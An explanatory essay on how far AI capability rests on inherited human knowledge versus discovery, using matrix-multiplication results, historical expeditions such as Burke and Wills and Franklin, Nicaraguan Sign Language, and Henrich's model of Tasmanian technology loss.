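# How much of AI's capability is inherited from human knowledge, and how much is discovery

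## What counts as inherited knowledge, and what counts as discovery?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote. That text records much of what earlier generations discovered, so a model that explains a disease or writes a sorting program may only be passing on their work. In 2026, such systems also proved theorems that no person had proved. Researchers disagree about how much of AI's ability comes from absorbing human knowledge and how much comes from discovery. Anthropologists and psychologists have long asked a similar question about how much a clever individual owes to the surrounding culture.

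Forecasters care about this question because AI that mostly absorbs what people know might slow down near the human frontier, the most that people collectively know or can do at a given time, as it runs out of things to absorb. AI that is good at discovery would have no particular reason to slow there. The answer therefore affects forecasts of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, which could in principle take months or decades. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, 2026), a paper for the OECD, counts both a plateau at about today's level and AI that broadly surpasses humans as plausible by 2030. An older, sceptical essay from Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, argued that language models are limited more by the knowledge available to them than by the volume of text. Forethought, a research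 group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre to get past such limits by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Some takeoff arguments also rely on the precedent of how fast humans pulled away from other apes.

### The basic terms

Inherited knowledge covers the facts, methods, concepts and tools that a learner takes from others instead of working them out. People rarely notice how much of it they use. *Culture's building blocks* describes an experiment in which pairs of participants built model cars from Lego. Nobody had to find out by trial that all four wheels must roll in the same direction, because people had already learned this over centuries of using wheeled vehicles.

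Discovery is finding something true or useful that was not in the knowledge the learner started with, so what counts as a discovery depends on the learner. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out unaided that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has made a discovery that is new only to the child. It is good evidence about the child, but it adds nothing to human knowledge.

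Recombination is discovery made by putting known ideas together in a new way. Shipbuilders, for instance, hung rudders on the kind of iron hinges already used for castle and cathedral doors. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) gives this example and cites a study of patents since 1870, which found that patents combining two or more earlier patents have become much more common than those that do not. Calling a result "mere recombination" therefore does not distinguish it from most human invention.

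Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a device that moves in only one direction. Someone invents a primitive version of a tool, a later user improves it, others adopt the improvement, and the next improver starts from there. Mesoudi and Thornton list four conditions: an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which is a form of culture, but it isn't cumulative because no meerkat has improved on the practice.

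Some of what people inherit is tacit knowledge, which is never fully written down and passes from person to person through practice and contact. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, mention the adze-makers of Langda, a village in New Guinea, whose apprentices start at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill. A system that learns only from text presumably misses much of what those apprentices learn.

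Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. To predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", a model needs a fact as well as some grammar. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that such training, at scale, already enabled earlier models to converse on many topics and adapt to new tasks from a handful of examples. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. A chess program can improve this way by playing against itself, with wins as the score.

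Scoring requires a verifier, which is anything that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker, a game's rules or an experiment. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) suggests that easy checking helps explain why AI has progressed quickly in some parts of mathematics. Its examples include FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them and a selection step keeps the best. Without a verifier, AI output can be mostly wrong and therefore of little use. In a DeepMind sweep through the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

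### A scale from recall to new concepts

Inheritance and discovery are two ends of a continuum, and it helps to mark five points along it: recalling a result, applying a known method to a new case, recombining methods, finding a new method, and framing a new concept or question. Matrix multiplication has an example of each.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough, with some extra additions. His method multiplies sums and differences of entries so that the unwanted parts cancel. For example, it gets one entry of the answer, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, by adding two of the seven products, a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, and it uses both products again in other entries. A model that writes out the seven products on request is recalling a textbook result.

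To multiply two 4×4 matrices, we can split each into four 2×2 blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and use it again to compute each block product. This applies a known method to a new case, and it takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating the step for ever larger matrices reduces the number of multiplications for n×n matrices from about n³ to about n^2.81. Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach.

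In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and an evolutionary procedure keeps the best, searched for an improvement on 49 and found a method that uses 48 multiplications over the complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, then used a symmetry of the problem to remove the need for complex numbers. Boden would class AlphaEvolve's search as exploratory creativity, which finds new possibilities in a space whose rules other people have set. Similarly, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, tuned a long-established technique, the laser method, and lowered the best bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

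In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) breaks the proof into its ingredients, many of which are old. Mathematicians have long known that multiplying polynomials takes little computation, and that the simplest polynomial products are also the simplest matrix products. The framework that turns these facts into a bound on ω is the asymptotic spectrum, which Strassen introduced in 1988. To that extent the proof recombines known ideas, but one step looks like a new method. One long polynomial multiplication can obviously compute two short ones if they are placed at opposite ends, where their results don't overlap. The proof fits in a third, related product as well. Amanov and colleagues credit the proof with "new ideas", and I don't see how this step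 could be recall.

They also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients, under a precise set of rules, can push the bound below 9/4. A fixed set of ideas can be exhausted, and the next improvement will need an ingredient from outside it.

Concepts and questions are at the far end of the scale. Strassen's 1969 result opened the question of how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices must grow with n. The answer is an exponent that is still unknown. *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* (2026) explains that the only proven lower limit is 2, because any method has to handle n² entries. The asymptotic spectrum is a good example of a new concept, since a proof still used it 38 years later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes judging concepts that AI discovers by much the same standard, namely whether they help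 to solve an open problem or open up many new directions. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes recognising which questions matter as the core of research.

The boundaries between these points are blurry. Boden concedes that any change to the rules of a space, however trivial, allows things that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. The scale is still good enough to show that some claims are out of date. For example, the matrix results of 2025 and 2026 have superseded the claim in *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) that language models help people get at what is already known but "are not innovators themselves".

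A result's place on the scale also depends on what was already in the stock, which can be hard to establish. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that would have "beaten the record" on a problem by rediscovering a code that was already public, had an audit step not caught the mistake. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data to the end of June 2026. For 57 problems, the register lists AI work with no significant human help and no comparable literature identified. For 24, someone found comparable literature afterwards. The entries include full, partial, incorrect and unverified results, so neither figure is a count of solved problems. Finding an old paper moves a problem from the first group to the second, even though the AI's reasoning is the same. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) points out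 that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists.

### Why there is no percentage

It is tempting to ask what share of AI's capability is inherited, and to expect an answer like 80%. A crude model shows the difficulty. Suppose that

output = knowledge × search,

where search means producing candidate answers and testing them. Give a system 10 units of each and its output is 100. Take away the knowledge and the output is zero; take away the search and it is zero again. Each factor seems to account for all of the output, and asking for the share of either is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. One can compare two systems. If one has twice the knowledge and three times the search of another, its output is six times as large, and logarithms assign about 39% of the gain to knowledge. But that is a statement about a difference between systems, and it needs a unit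 of knowledge that nobody has.

The time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* estimates it as roughly b^m (omitting a constant of order one), where b is the effective number of choices at each step and m is the length of the shortest proof. With b = 2, a proof of 60 steps takes about 10¹⁸ attempts. If a learner inherits a concept that cuts the proof to 30 steps, the search takes about 10⁹ attempts, a billion times fewer. Doubling the computing power only extends the search to proofs one step longer. The same work reports that the longest proof in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, runs to about 600 lines. Without the library's nested definitions, it would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ lines, far too many for any amount of search to produce.

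Knowledge without search also fails, because there is nothing to copy until someone makes a discovery. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a string-pulling trick spread from one knowledgeable bumblebee to most of a colony's foragers, although almost no bee could invent the trick alone.

Boden observed in 2009 that a computer could combine stored ideas endlessly but lacked the rich store of knowledge needed to pick out the combinations worth having. On this account, inherited knowledge both supplies the material for a search and guides it, which makes a clean division between the two even less likely.

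### Taking the inheritance away

A more usable approach is to remove the inheritance and see what remains. Researchers who study culture already use this test in their definitions. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues, 2025) defines ratcheting by products so complex that naive individuals are very unlikely to recreate them from scratch. *Ratcheting up the ratchet* calls behaviour within a species' existing cognitive repertoire the "zone of latent solutions", and places chimpanzee traditions there.

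One way to separate inherited knowledge from discovery is to take away the inherited knowledge and see what people or machines can still do. The explorers Burke and Wills were in this position when they entered the Australian interior without the local knowledge they needed. For AI, researchers can build a vintage model, which is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, and check whether it reaches later discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* considers a more extreme version called "MathZero", which would start from the foundations alone and have to rediscover all of human mathematics. Some existing systems began with very little mathematics and still found significant concepts, mostly in arithmetic and other elementary topics. So some ability to discover can remain without most inherited knowledge, at least while the designers leave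 the axioms and the search procedure in place.

The test has weaknesses. Researchers can seldom remove all the inherited knowledge, and in AI experiments the main worry is leakage, where later knowledge slips into training data meant to exclude it. They can also remove too much, because a model trained on less text may be worse at reasoning in general, as well as lacking the removed facts. Any mathematician raised without mathematics would do badly on the same test, so a poor result shows that the learner depends on inherited knowledge for that task, not that it would discover nothing with that knowledge restored.

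One also has to say whose output is being measured. What a single learner can do alone is one question, and what a population can build over time is another. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, kept them apart by design. They asked 21 children aged four to six to build a tower as tall as possible on their own, and another 80 to build in transmission chains, where each participant learns from the one before and passes the result on. A gap between the two groups would measure what the chain adds to the individual. The matrix story has a chain of its own: Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalised OpenAI's three-for-one step and by the end of October had an explicit algorithm where the original proof only showed that one exists. A discovery by AI had become part of what a human inherits. (The algorithm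 is useless in practice, because its hidden constants are enormous.)

How fast the frontier moves is a third question, which the other two don't settle. Mesoudi and Thornton report that in some models accumulation slows because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, while in others recombination makes the number of traits grow exponentially. Recent progress on matrix multiplication has been both slow and fast. The refinement of August 2026 lowered the bound on ω by 0.00016, and the proof released in October lowered it by a further 0.12, about 750 times as much.

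## How do people fare without the local knowledge they need?

In August 1860 an expedition left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north, with 70 animals and about 21 tonnes of stores. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, had no experience of exploration, and the surveyor William John Wills did the navigating. Burke divided the party several times, so only four men made the last stage, from a depot at Cooper Creek in the dry interior to the northern coast and back. Charles Gray died on the return journey. Burke, Wills and John King reached the depot on the evening of 21 April 1861. The men they had left there had waited four months and had set out for home earlier that day.

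Many writers have told what followed as a lesson about inherited knowledge, in which explorers starved where Aboriginal people lived well. Phoenix (2017) checked the story against the expedition's records, walked the whole route, and concluded in *More like a picnic party* that parts of the usual version are wrong.

### Nardoo at Cooper Creek

The depot party had buried about 99 kilograms of food, mostly oatmeal, sugar and flour. The three men took it and headed down the creek, hoping to reach a livestock station near Mount Hopeless. One camel sank in a bog at the end of April, and they shot it. On 7 May the other camel could not stand, even without a load. Without pack animals they could not carry enough water to cross the desert to the south, though they tried again later that month.

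The Yandruwandha, who lived along that part of the creek, fed them generously. Wills's *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide* describes a meeting on 2 May at which the explorers received fish and cake, and gave fish-hooks and sugar in return. Five days later they got more fish and bread than they could eat. The bread came from nardoo, a fern that grows in shallow water and leaves hard, dark spore cases on the ground when it dies back. On 10 May Wills went looking for it and could not find "a single tree of it", apparently expecting something much taller. A week later King happened to notice the spore cases on a flat. Wills wrote that with this knowledge they could support themselves on the creek.

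The explorers still lacked most of the local method for gathering and preparing nardoo. Phoenix thinks they picked up the spore cases one at a time, whereas Yandruwandha women swept them up with cane grass brooms. Preparing nardoo was women's work, and the Yandruwandha would have given male guests the finished food without teaching them to make it. The explorers had no grinding stone until they found a pounding stone at a deserted shelter. Pounding was so slow that they mixed the nardoo with flour until the flour ran out.

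The explorers also lost the help of their Yandruwandha hosts. While Wills was away visiting the depot, a Yandruwandha man who had brought fish took an oilcloth, and Burke fired a revolver in the air. Wills realised how much the explorers depended on the Yandruwandha, and in early June he went to stay with them to see whether he could live as they did. When all three explorers tried to move next to the camp on 7 June, the Yandruwandha had gone. By 20 June the men had nothing left to eat but nardoo.

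Wills recorded his decline almost daily. He had a good appetite and enjoyed the nardoo, yet he grew too weak to stand, and his pulse fell to 48. In his last entry he wrote that starvation on nardoo was "by no means very unpleasant" apart from the weakness. Burke and King left him with food and water and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke soon died, and King returned to find Wills dead too. King then joined the Yandruwandha, who looked after him until a relief party arrived on 15 September. They "appeared to feel great compassion for me", he said in testimony that the National Museum of Australia reproduces.

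### What killed them

In his last letter to his father, who printed it in *A Successful Exploration of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria*, Wills blamed a "want of nutriment" in the food. A popular explanation since then has been poisoning, because nardoo contains thiaminase I, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). According to *Naturally Occurring Food Toxins*, a body without thiamine gets too little energy from sugar. A person can therefore weaken while still eating. Severe deficiency causes beriberi, a disease that brings muscular weakness, an enlarged heart and loss of appetite.

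On this account the Yandruwandha knew how to make nardoo safe and the explorers did not. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says the seed is toxic unless it is soaked in water. But the researchers who proposed the theory disagreed about which step the explorers missed. Bergin argued in 1982 that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it into bread, while the explorers ate it as raw porridge. The biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary argued nearly the reverse in *Nature* in 1994. They thought that plenty of water made the enzyme less active, and that the explorers went wrong by baking their flour without enough of it. *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, a medical review, supports Earl and McCleary on one point. It notes that the thiaminase in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, whereas cooking destroys most others.

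Phoenix objects that neither version fits the witnesses' accounts. Alfred Howitt, who led the relief party, wrote that the women pounded the seeds and baked them as cakes. Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of Yandruwandha, described crushing them, rocking them in a wooden dish, adding water and spooning up the mixture with a mussel shell. The Yandruwandha evidently ate nardoo both ways, and they had served both to the explorers. Phoenix adds that one would not expect a slow pulse and a clear mind in beriberi. Wills's good appetite doesn't fit well either. But Phoenix accepts that the men were short of thiamine, and that weeks of eating only nardoo may have made this worse. The Yandruwandha ate it with fish, mussels and other foods.

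Some arithmetic supports Phoenix. Wills put the daily supply of nardoo at four to five pounds for three men, or about 600 to 750 grams each. A chemist who analysed a small sample in 1985 found 128 kilocalories per 100 grams, which gives each man about 770 to 960 kilocalories a day, roughly 30% of what the chemist estimated he needed. The men could therefore have starved even if they had prepared the nardoo perfectly.

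Burke and Wills are a poor example of hidden knowledge in a tradition if a missing step in a recipe did not kill them. A better example is manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat. *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) describes how cooks there remove its cyanide by scraping, grating, soaking and boiling it, then leaving it for two days. Few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody skips the steps, so a newcomer would have trouble discovering what the steps are for. Burke and Wills lacked more ordinary knowledge: where food was, how to gather it quickly, how to catch enough fish, and how to stay on good terms with the people who could do these things. The Yandruwandha did not live in a land of plenty either, though some recent writers suggest they did. Phoenix points out that even in a good season they relied on nardoo, which takes a lot of work and gives little nourishment.

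### Franklin, Rae and the Inuit

In his last letter, Wills compared his position with that of a cousin who had died in the Arctic with Sir John Franklin. Franklin had sailed from England in May 1845 with two naval ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, to find a sea route across the top of North America. Archaeology Magazine's *Grim Evidence from the Arctic* (2025) puts the number aboard at departure at 134; five went home from Greenland, leaving 129 including Franklin. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure* (2018), three men died during the first winter, and ice trapped the ships off King William Island in September 1846. In April 1848 the 105 men still alive abandoned the ships and walked south towards the mainland, but none survived.

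Inuit had lived in the region for generations, and Holmes mentions that one nearby bay was called Uqsuqtuuq, "lots of fat". They knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps, and these skills depend on one another. In winter a hunter has to find a seal's breathing hole in the ice, wait beside it, and strike with a harpoon whose head stays in the animal. The seal provides meat and oil, and the oil fuels the lamp that warms the house and melts ice for drinking. Someone who works out how to build the snow house but not how to hunt seals remains cold, thirsty and hungry. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a crew needs ten such skills and has an even chance of working out each one in time. Its chance of getting all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

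Ignorance is not the only explanation for the deaths. According to Western News, the anthropologist Owen Beattie concluded in the 1980s that the men probably died of pneumonia and tuberculosis, with lead from badly soldered food tins contributing. The 2018 study tested the lead theory on the men's bones. If they had absorbed much of their lead on the voyage, those who lived longest should have had it spread more widely through their bones. Bone that formed near the time of death should also have contained more lead than older bone, according to Western University's *Study questions role of lead in Franklin Expedition deaths*. The results did not support a major role for lead. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the latest research indicates that the men split into groups after April 1848 and died of starvation, scurvy, exposure, exhaustion and chronic illness, among other causes.

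The crew may also have been unlucky with the weather. Ice cores from the Canadian Arctic suggest that the period was unusually cold, and the ships stayed trapped in the ice through the summer of 1847. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed the party of 105 that arrived on foot, in country where Inuit families spread out to hunt.

John Rae, a doctor who worked for the Hudson's Bay Company, managed much better in the same region. He learned from Inuit and Cree how to travel light, hunt, and build snow houses, and he twice wintered at Repulse Bay with a small party that lived largely on what it shot and caught. In 1854 he brought back the first news of Franklin's men, which he had heard from Inuit, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Rae's career is good evidence that an adult outsider can learn Arctic skills from people who have them. It is weaker evidence that the lack of those skills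 killed Franklin's crew, because Rae had worked in the north for more than a decade before his first winter at Repulse Bay and had far fewer people to feed.

### What the explorers' deaths can establish

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks such cases show how little people can do with intelligence alone. Franklin's men were mostly young and healthy and had no children or old people to support, yet in three years they did not learn to live as the Inuit did. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who worked with Henrich on the theory that culture explains human success better than individual intelligence does, also infer that intelligent, motivated adults could not reinvent in months what had taken generations to develop. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich adds that wherever stranded explorers could not find food or make clothes, there was always an Aboriginal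 group that could. This is the best part of the argument because it compares people in the same place, and there is no reason to think the explorers were less intelligent than the locals.

However, writers choose these expeditions because they ended badly. Nearly all European expeditions to remote places lacked some local knowledge, including the ones that came home, so we learn little from finding the same lack among the dead. We would need to compare the death rate of travellers without local knowledge with that of similar travellers who had it, and a handful of famous disasters can't supply either rate.

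The explorers also had less time to learn than it seems. Burke's party had already travelled about 3,500 kilometres in 127 days when it had to start living off the land, and Burke and Wills were dead about ten weeks later. Franklin's crew spent three years in the Arctic, but for most of that time they had ships and stores and no pressing need to hunt seals. By the time they needed to hunt, many were probably too ill to learn such a difficult skill.

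Both groups also brought their own culture, including guns, compasses, preserved food and firm ideas about how to travel, and some of it got in the way. The men at Cooper Creek gave away fish-hooks in May and were starving in June. In its notice for the book *The Aboriginal story of Burke and Wills*, CSIRO says their fundamental failure was not profiting from Aboriginal knowledge. That is a failure to learn from others rather than a failure to invent. The explorers tried only briefly to do either, so their deaths are a poor measure of how hard invention is.

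### Two wrecks on one island

Nobody lived on the Auckland Islands, south of New Zealand, when two ships were wrecked there in 1864, so the survivors had no locals to learn from. Neither crew knew about the other. The schooner *Grafton* ran aground on the main island in January with five men aboard, and all five survived for more than a year and a half. The *Invercauld* hit the other end of the same island in May, and 19 of the 25 people aboard got ashore. Only three of them were still alive when a passing ship picked them up a year later.

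On the Auckland Islands, the *Grafton*'s crew ate sea lions, built a cabin, made soap and turned hides into shoes. François Raynal built a forge with bellows and made tools and fittings to enlarge the ship's dinghy. Three of the men sailed it to Stewart Island, and help then reached the other two. None of them had inherited knowledge of how to live on the islands, so local knowledge isn't always necessary. But they had inherited carpentry, metalworking and seamanship, and they survived by adapting these skills to a new place.

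Local knowledge cannot explain why the *Grafton*'s crew did so much better than the *Invercauld*'s, since neither had any. The *Grafton* was wrecked in summer, close enough to shore for the men to strip it of timber, canvas and tools. The *Invercauld* broke up quickly as winter approached, and its crew landed with almost nothing. The *Grafton*'s men also worked together closely, while the *Invercauld*'s larger crew soon scattered and left weaker members behind. With only two wrecks, we can't tell how much the season, the salvaged supplies or the cooperation mattered, but any of them could also have affected the fate of Burke's or Franklin's men.

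### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Deaf children in Nicaragua pose a more serious challenge to the idea that complex skills need many generations to develop. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and relied on gestures they improvised with their hearing families. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. Teachers tried, with little success, to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading. Among themselves, the children combined their gestures into a shared system, and younger children who joined later developed it into a full language.

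Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied part of this change in a 2004 paper in *Science*. They showed a cartoon to deaf signers who had entered the community at different times, and to hearing Spanish speakers, and asked them to describe what happened. In one scene a cat rolls down a steep street. The hearing people's gestures showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and signers from the first cohort often did the same. Signers from later cohorts more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs look less like the event, but they are more useful because a signer can combine them with other signs to describe other events. There was no older sign language from which the later children could have copied this habit.

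In Harvard Magazine, Henrich describes language as emerging gradually, from a couple of hand gestures to more symbols and then norms for combining them. The Nicaraguan children went through something like this sequence in a couple of decades. They had advantages that the first speakers lacked, including hearing relatives who gestured at them and brains that had evolved among language users. Each cohort also started with what the last one had made, so this is an example of cumulative culture, but it was very fast, and the children produced much of the structure themselves.

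The children's circumstances were almost the opposite of the explorers'. Hundreds of children met daily for years with nothing urgent at stake, and new learners kept arriving who could rework what was already there. The explorers at Cooper Creek were only three men, already exhausted, and two died within about ten weeks. Their deaths are some evidence that individuals cannot quickly reinvent a whole way of life, but they don't show a limit on what a population can discover when it has time.

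## Why do societies lose technologies?

A population with plenty of time can also lose knowledge. Several societies have lost skills that their ancestors relied on for generations. Tasmania is the most debated case. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea flooded the land bridge and cut the Tasmanians off from the mainland.

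Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians lost part of their technology because they had too few people to learn from. If so, how much a society can know depends partly on how many people share their skills, even when its members are as intelligent as anyone else.

### Tasmania

When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. They hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people 200 km to the north had almost all of the Tasmanians' tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

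The best evidence of an actual loss comes from bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and no European observer mentioned any. Some were probably used to make warm clothes. Aboriginal people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks, while the Tasmanians, in a cooler climate, slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin.

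Fishing is a more doubtful case. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites between 8,000 and 5,000 years old, and fish may have supplied about 21% of the meat people ate. The bones had disappeared by 3,800 years ago. Early visitors reported that Tasmanians were amazed to see Europeans catching fish and disgusted at the idea of eating fish. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett thinks the bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich objects that seal bones keep appearing in the sites until European contact, while fish bones don't.

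For much of the rest of the list, including boomerangs and spear-throwers, the main evidence of loss is that mainlanders had them and Tasmanians did not. Henrich accepts that the Tasmanians may never have developed some of them. Not everything declined over the same period. Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer, and people fetched the stone for them from further away.

### Greenland and the Pacific

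The Inughuit of north-west Greenland lost the kayak and the bow before Europeans first met them in 1818, according to *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016). Without boats they spent the summer on land, eating food they had stored in spring, and without bows they could not hunt caribou (Nunatsiaq News, *Taissumani, July 10*). Their numbers were falling. Around 1863 a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq arrived with a small group from Baffin Island, who reintroduced kayaks, fish spears, and bows and arrows (The Canadian Encyclopedia).

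A massive epidemic probably caused the loss by killing many of the people who knew how to make these things. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich date the epidemic to the 1820s, but that is too late if the kayaks had disappeared by 1818. Archaeologists have little other evidence for dating the loss, because kayaks rarely survive. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2017), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, worked from a single boat found in 1921.

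The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described similar losses in the Pacific in a 1912 paper, *The Disappearance of Useful Arts*. The people of the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By Rivers's time they had only bamboo catamarans, which were no use for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. On the neighbouring Banks Islands, people stopped making canoes altogether for a time. People on the largest island had begun to relearn the craft by the mid-19th century, but their new canoes were cruder than the old ones. All of these islands had the materials for canoes, and their people probably still needed good boats. Rivers suspected that often only a few specialists knew such crafts, so a craft could disappear when they died.

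Tasmanian bone tools declined over more than 4,000 years. The death of a few experts is a poor explanation for such a slow decline, because it could end a craft within a generation. Henrich's model is meant to explain how a skill can decline even when nothing happens to the experts.

### A model of imperfect copying

Suppose N people are learning a skill, such as making nets, by trying to copy the best net-maker. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner falls short of the best net-maker by an amount α (alpha). Learners make different mistakes, and β (beta) measures how widely their results vary. Through luck or experiment, a few end up better than the person they copied. All improvement in the model comes from these few learners, and the next generation copies the best of them.

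Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak is at (best − α), where "best" is the skill of the person everyone copied. Its average is slightly above the peak, by 0.577β, so the average skill of the new generation is

best − α + 0.577β.

To find how much the average has changed, we also need to know how far the best person was above the old average. If the curve peaks at m, the chance that one person's skill is below x is exp(−e^(−(x−m)/β)). The chance that all N people are below x is this number raised to the power N, which works out as the same curve moved up by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the average person. Adding this gain gives Henrich's result:

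change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Copying errors lower the average skill level by α each time the skill is passed on. Copying the best person raises the average, and the gain is larger when there are more people to choose from. The two effects balance when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577), where β measures how much learners' results vary. For a skill with α/β = 7, that is about 616 learners. With fewer, the skill declines even though everyone copies the best person available. A harder skill with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670.

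Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and excludes children, older people and whichever sex does not do the task, which leaves about 800 learners. The table compares a pool of 800 learners with one of 4,000.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill steady | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
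| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.26β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.26β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.74β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.74β |

If isolation reduced the pool from 4,000 to 800, a skill with α/β = 8 would go from improving to declining, while easier skills would keep improving, but more slowly. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools got better while bone tools disappeared, and why the lost skills never came back. An inventive person might make a good barbed spear, but copying errors would soon remove the skill again. Henrich thinks this explanation is better than the simpler idea that small groups lose skills by chance, because random losses would not be concentrated in the hardest skills, and people would sometimes reinvent what they had lost.

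Making the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, is an example of a hard skill. It took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and a small error could ruin the arrow. The ratios in the table are only illustrations, because Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real craft. He hoped experimental archaeologists would supply some.

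### The dispute over population size

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the trouble. Harry Allen argued that they did better without fishing because they had seals and mutton-birds. Ron Vanderwal suggested that grease may keep out the cold and wet better than clothes do. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived on a similar but colder coast and also hunted seals, yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn canoes and fur capes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that a cold coast makes such tools useless, but it is weaker evidence about the role of population because the two places differed in other ways.

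The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian technology was adequate for its setting, and that the environment explains hunter-gatherers' tools better than population does. Henrich defended the model that same year in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues published a broader critique in *PNAS*, arguing that the model links population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence, including the evidence from Tasmania.

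Henrich's 2004 model assumes that everyone learns from the best performer, which is questionable. Researchers have estimated that people in some small-scale societies learn 70 to 80% of their craft skills from their parents, although Henrich doubts the methods behind those figures. His paper includes a version of the model with parental teaching that requires the same number of learners, but it assumes children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they instead copy their parents as badly as they copy anyone else, and only a quarter of learners go to the best performer, keeping up a skill with α/β = 7 could take up to four times as many people, or about 2,460 instead of 616. The model still works with this change, but total population becomes a poorer guide to which skills a society can keep.

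The speed of the decline is another difficulty. With 800 learners and α/β = 8, the best maker starts 6.7β above the average, and skill falls by 0.74β per generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the best maker would be worse than the average maker had been at the start. But Tasmanian bone tools lasted for thousands of years after the sea rose. Henrich expects the decline to stop once people reach simpler techniques that are easier to copy, and it may slow before then. In that case, the model can fit almost any speed of decline, so the long Tasmanian record is a weaker test of it than it seems.

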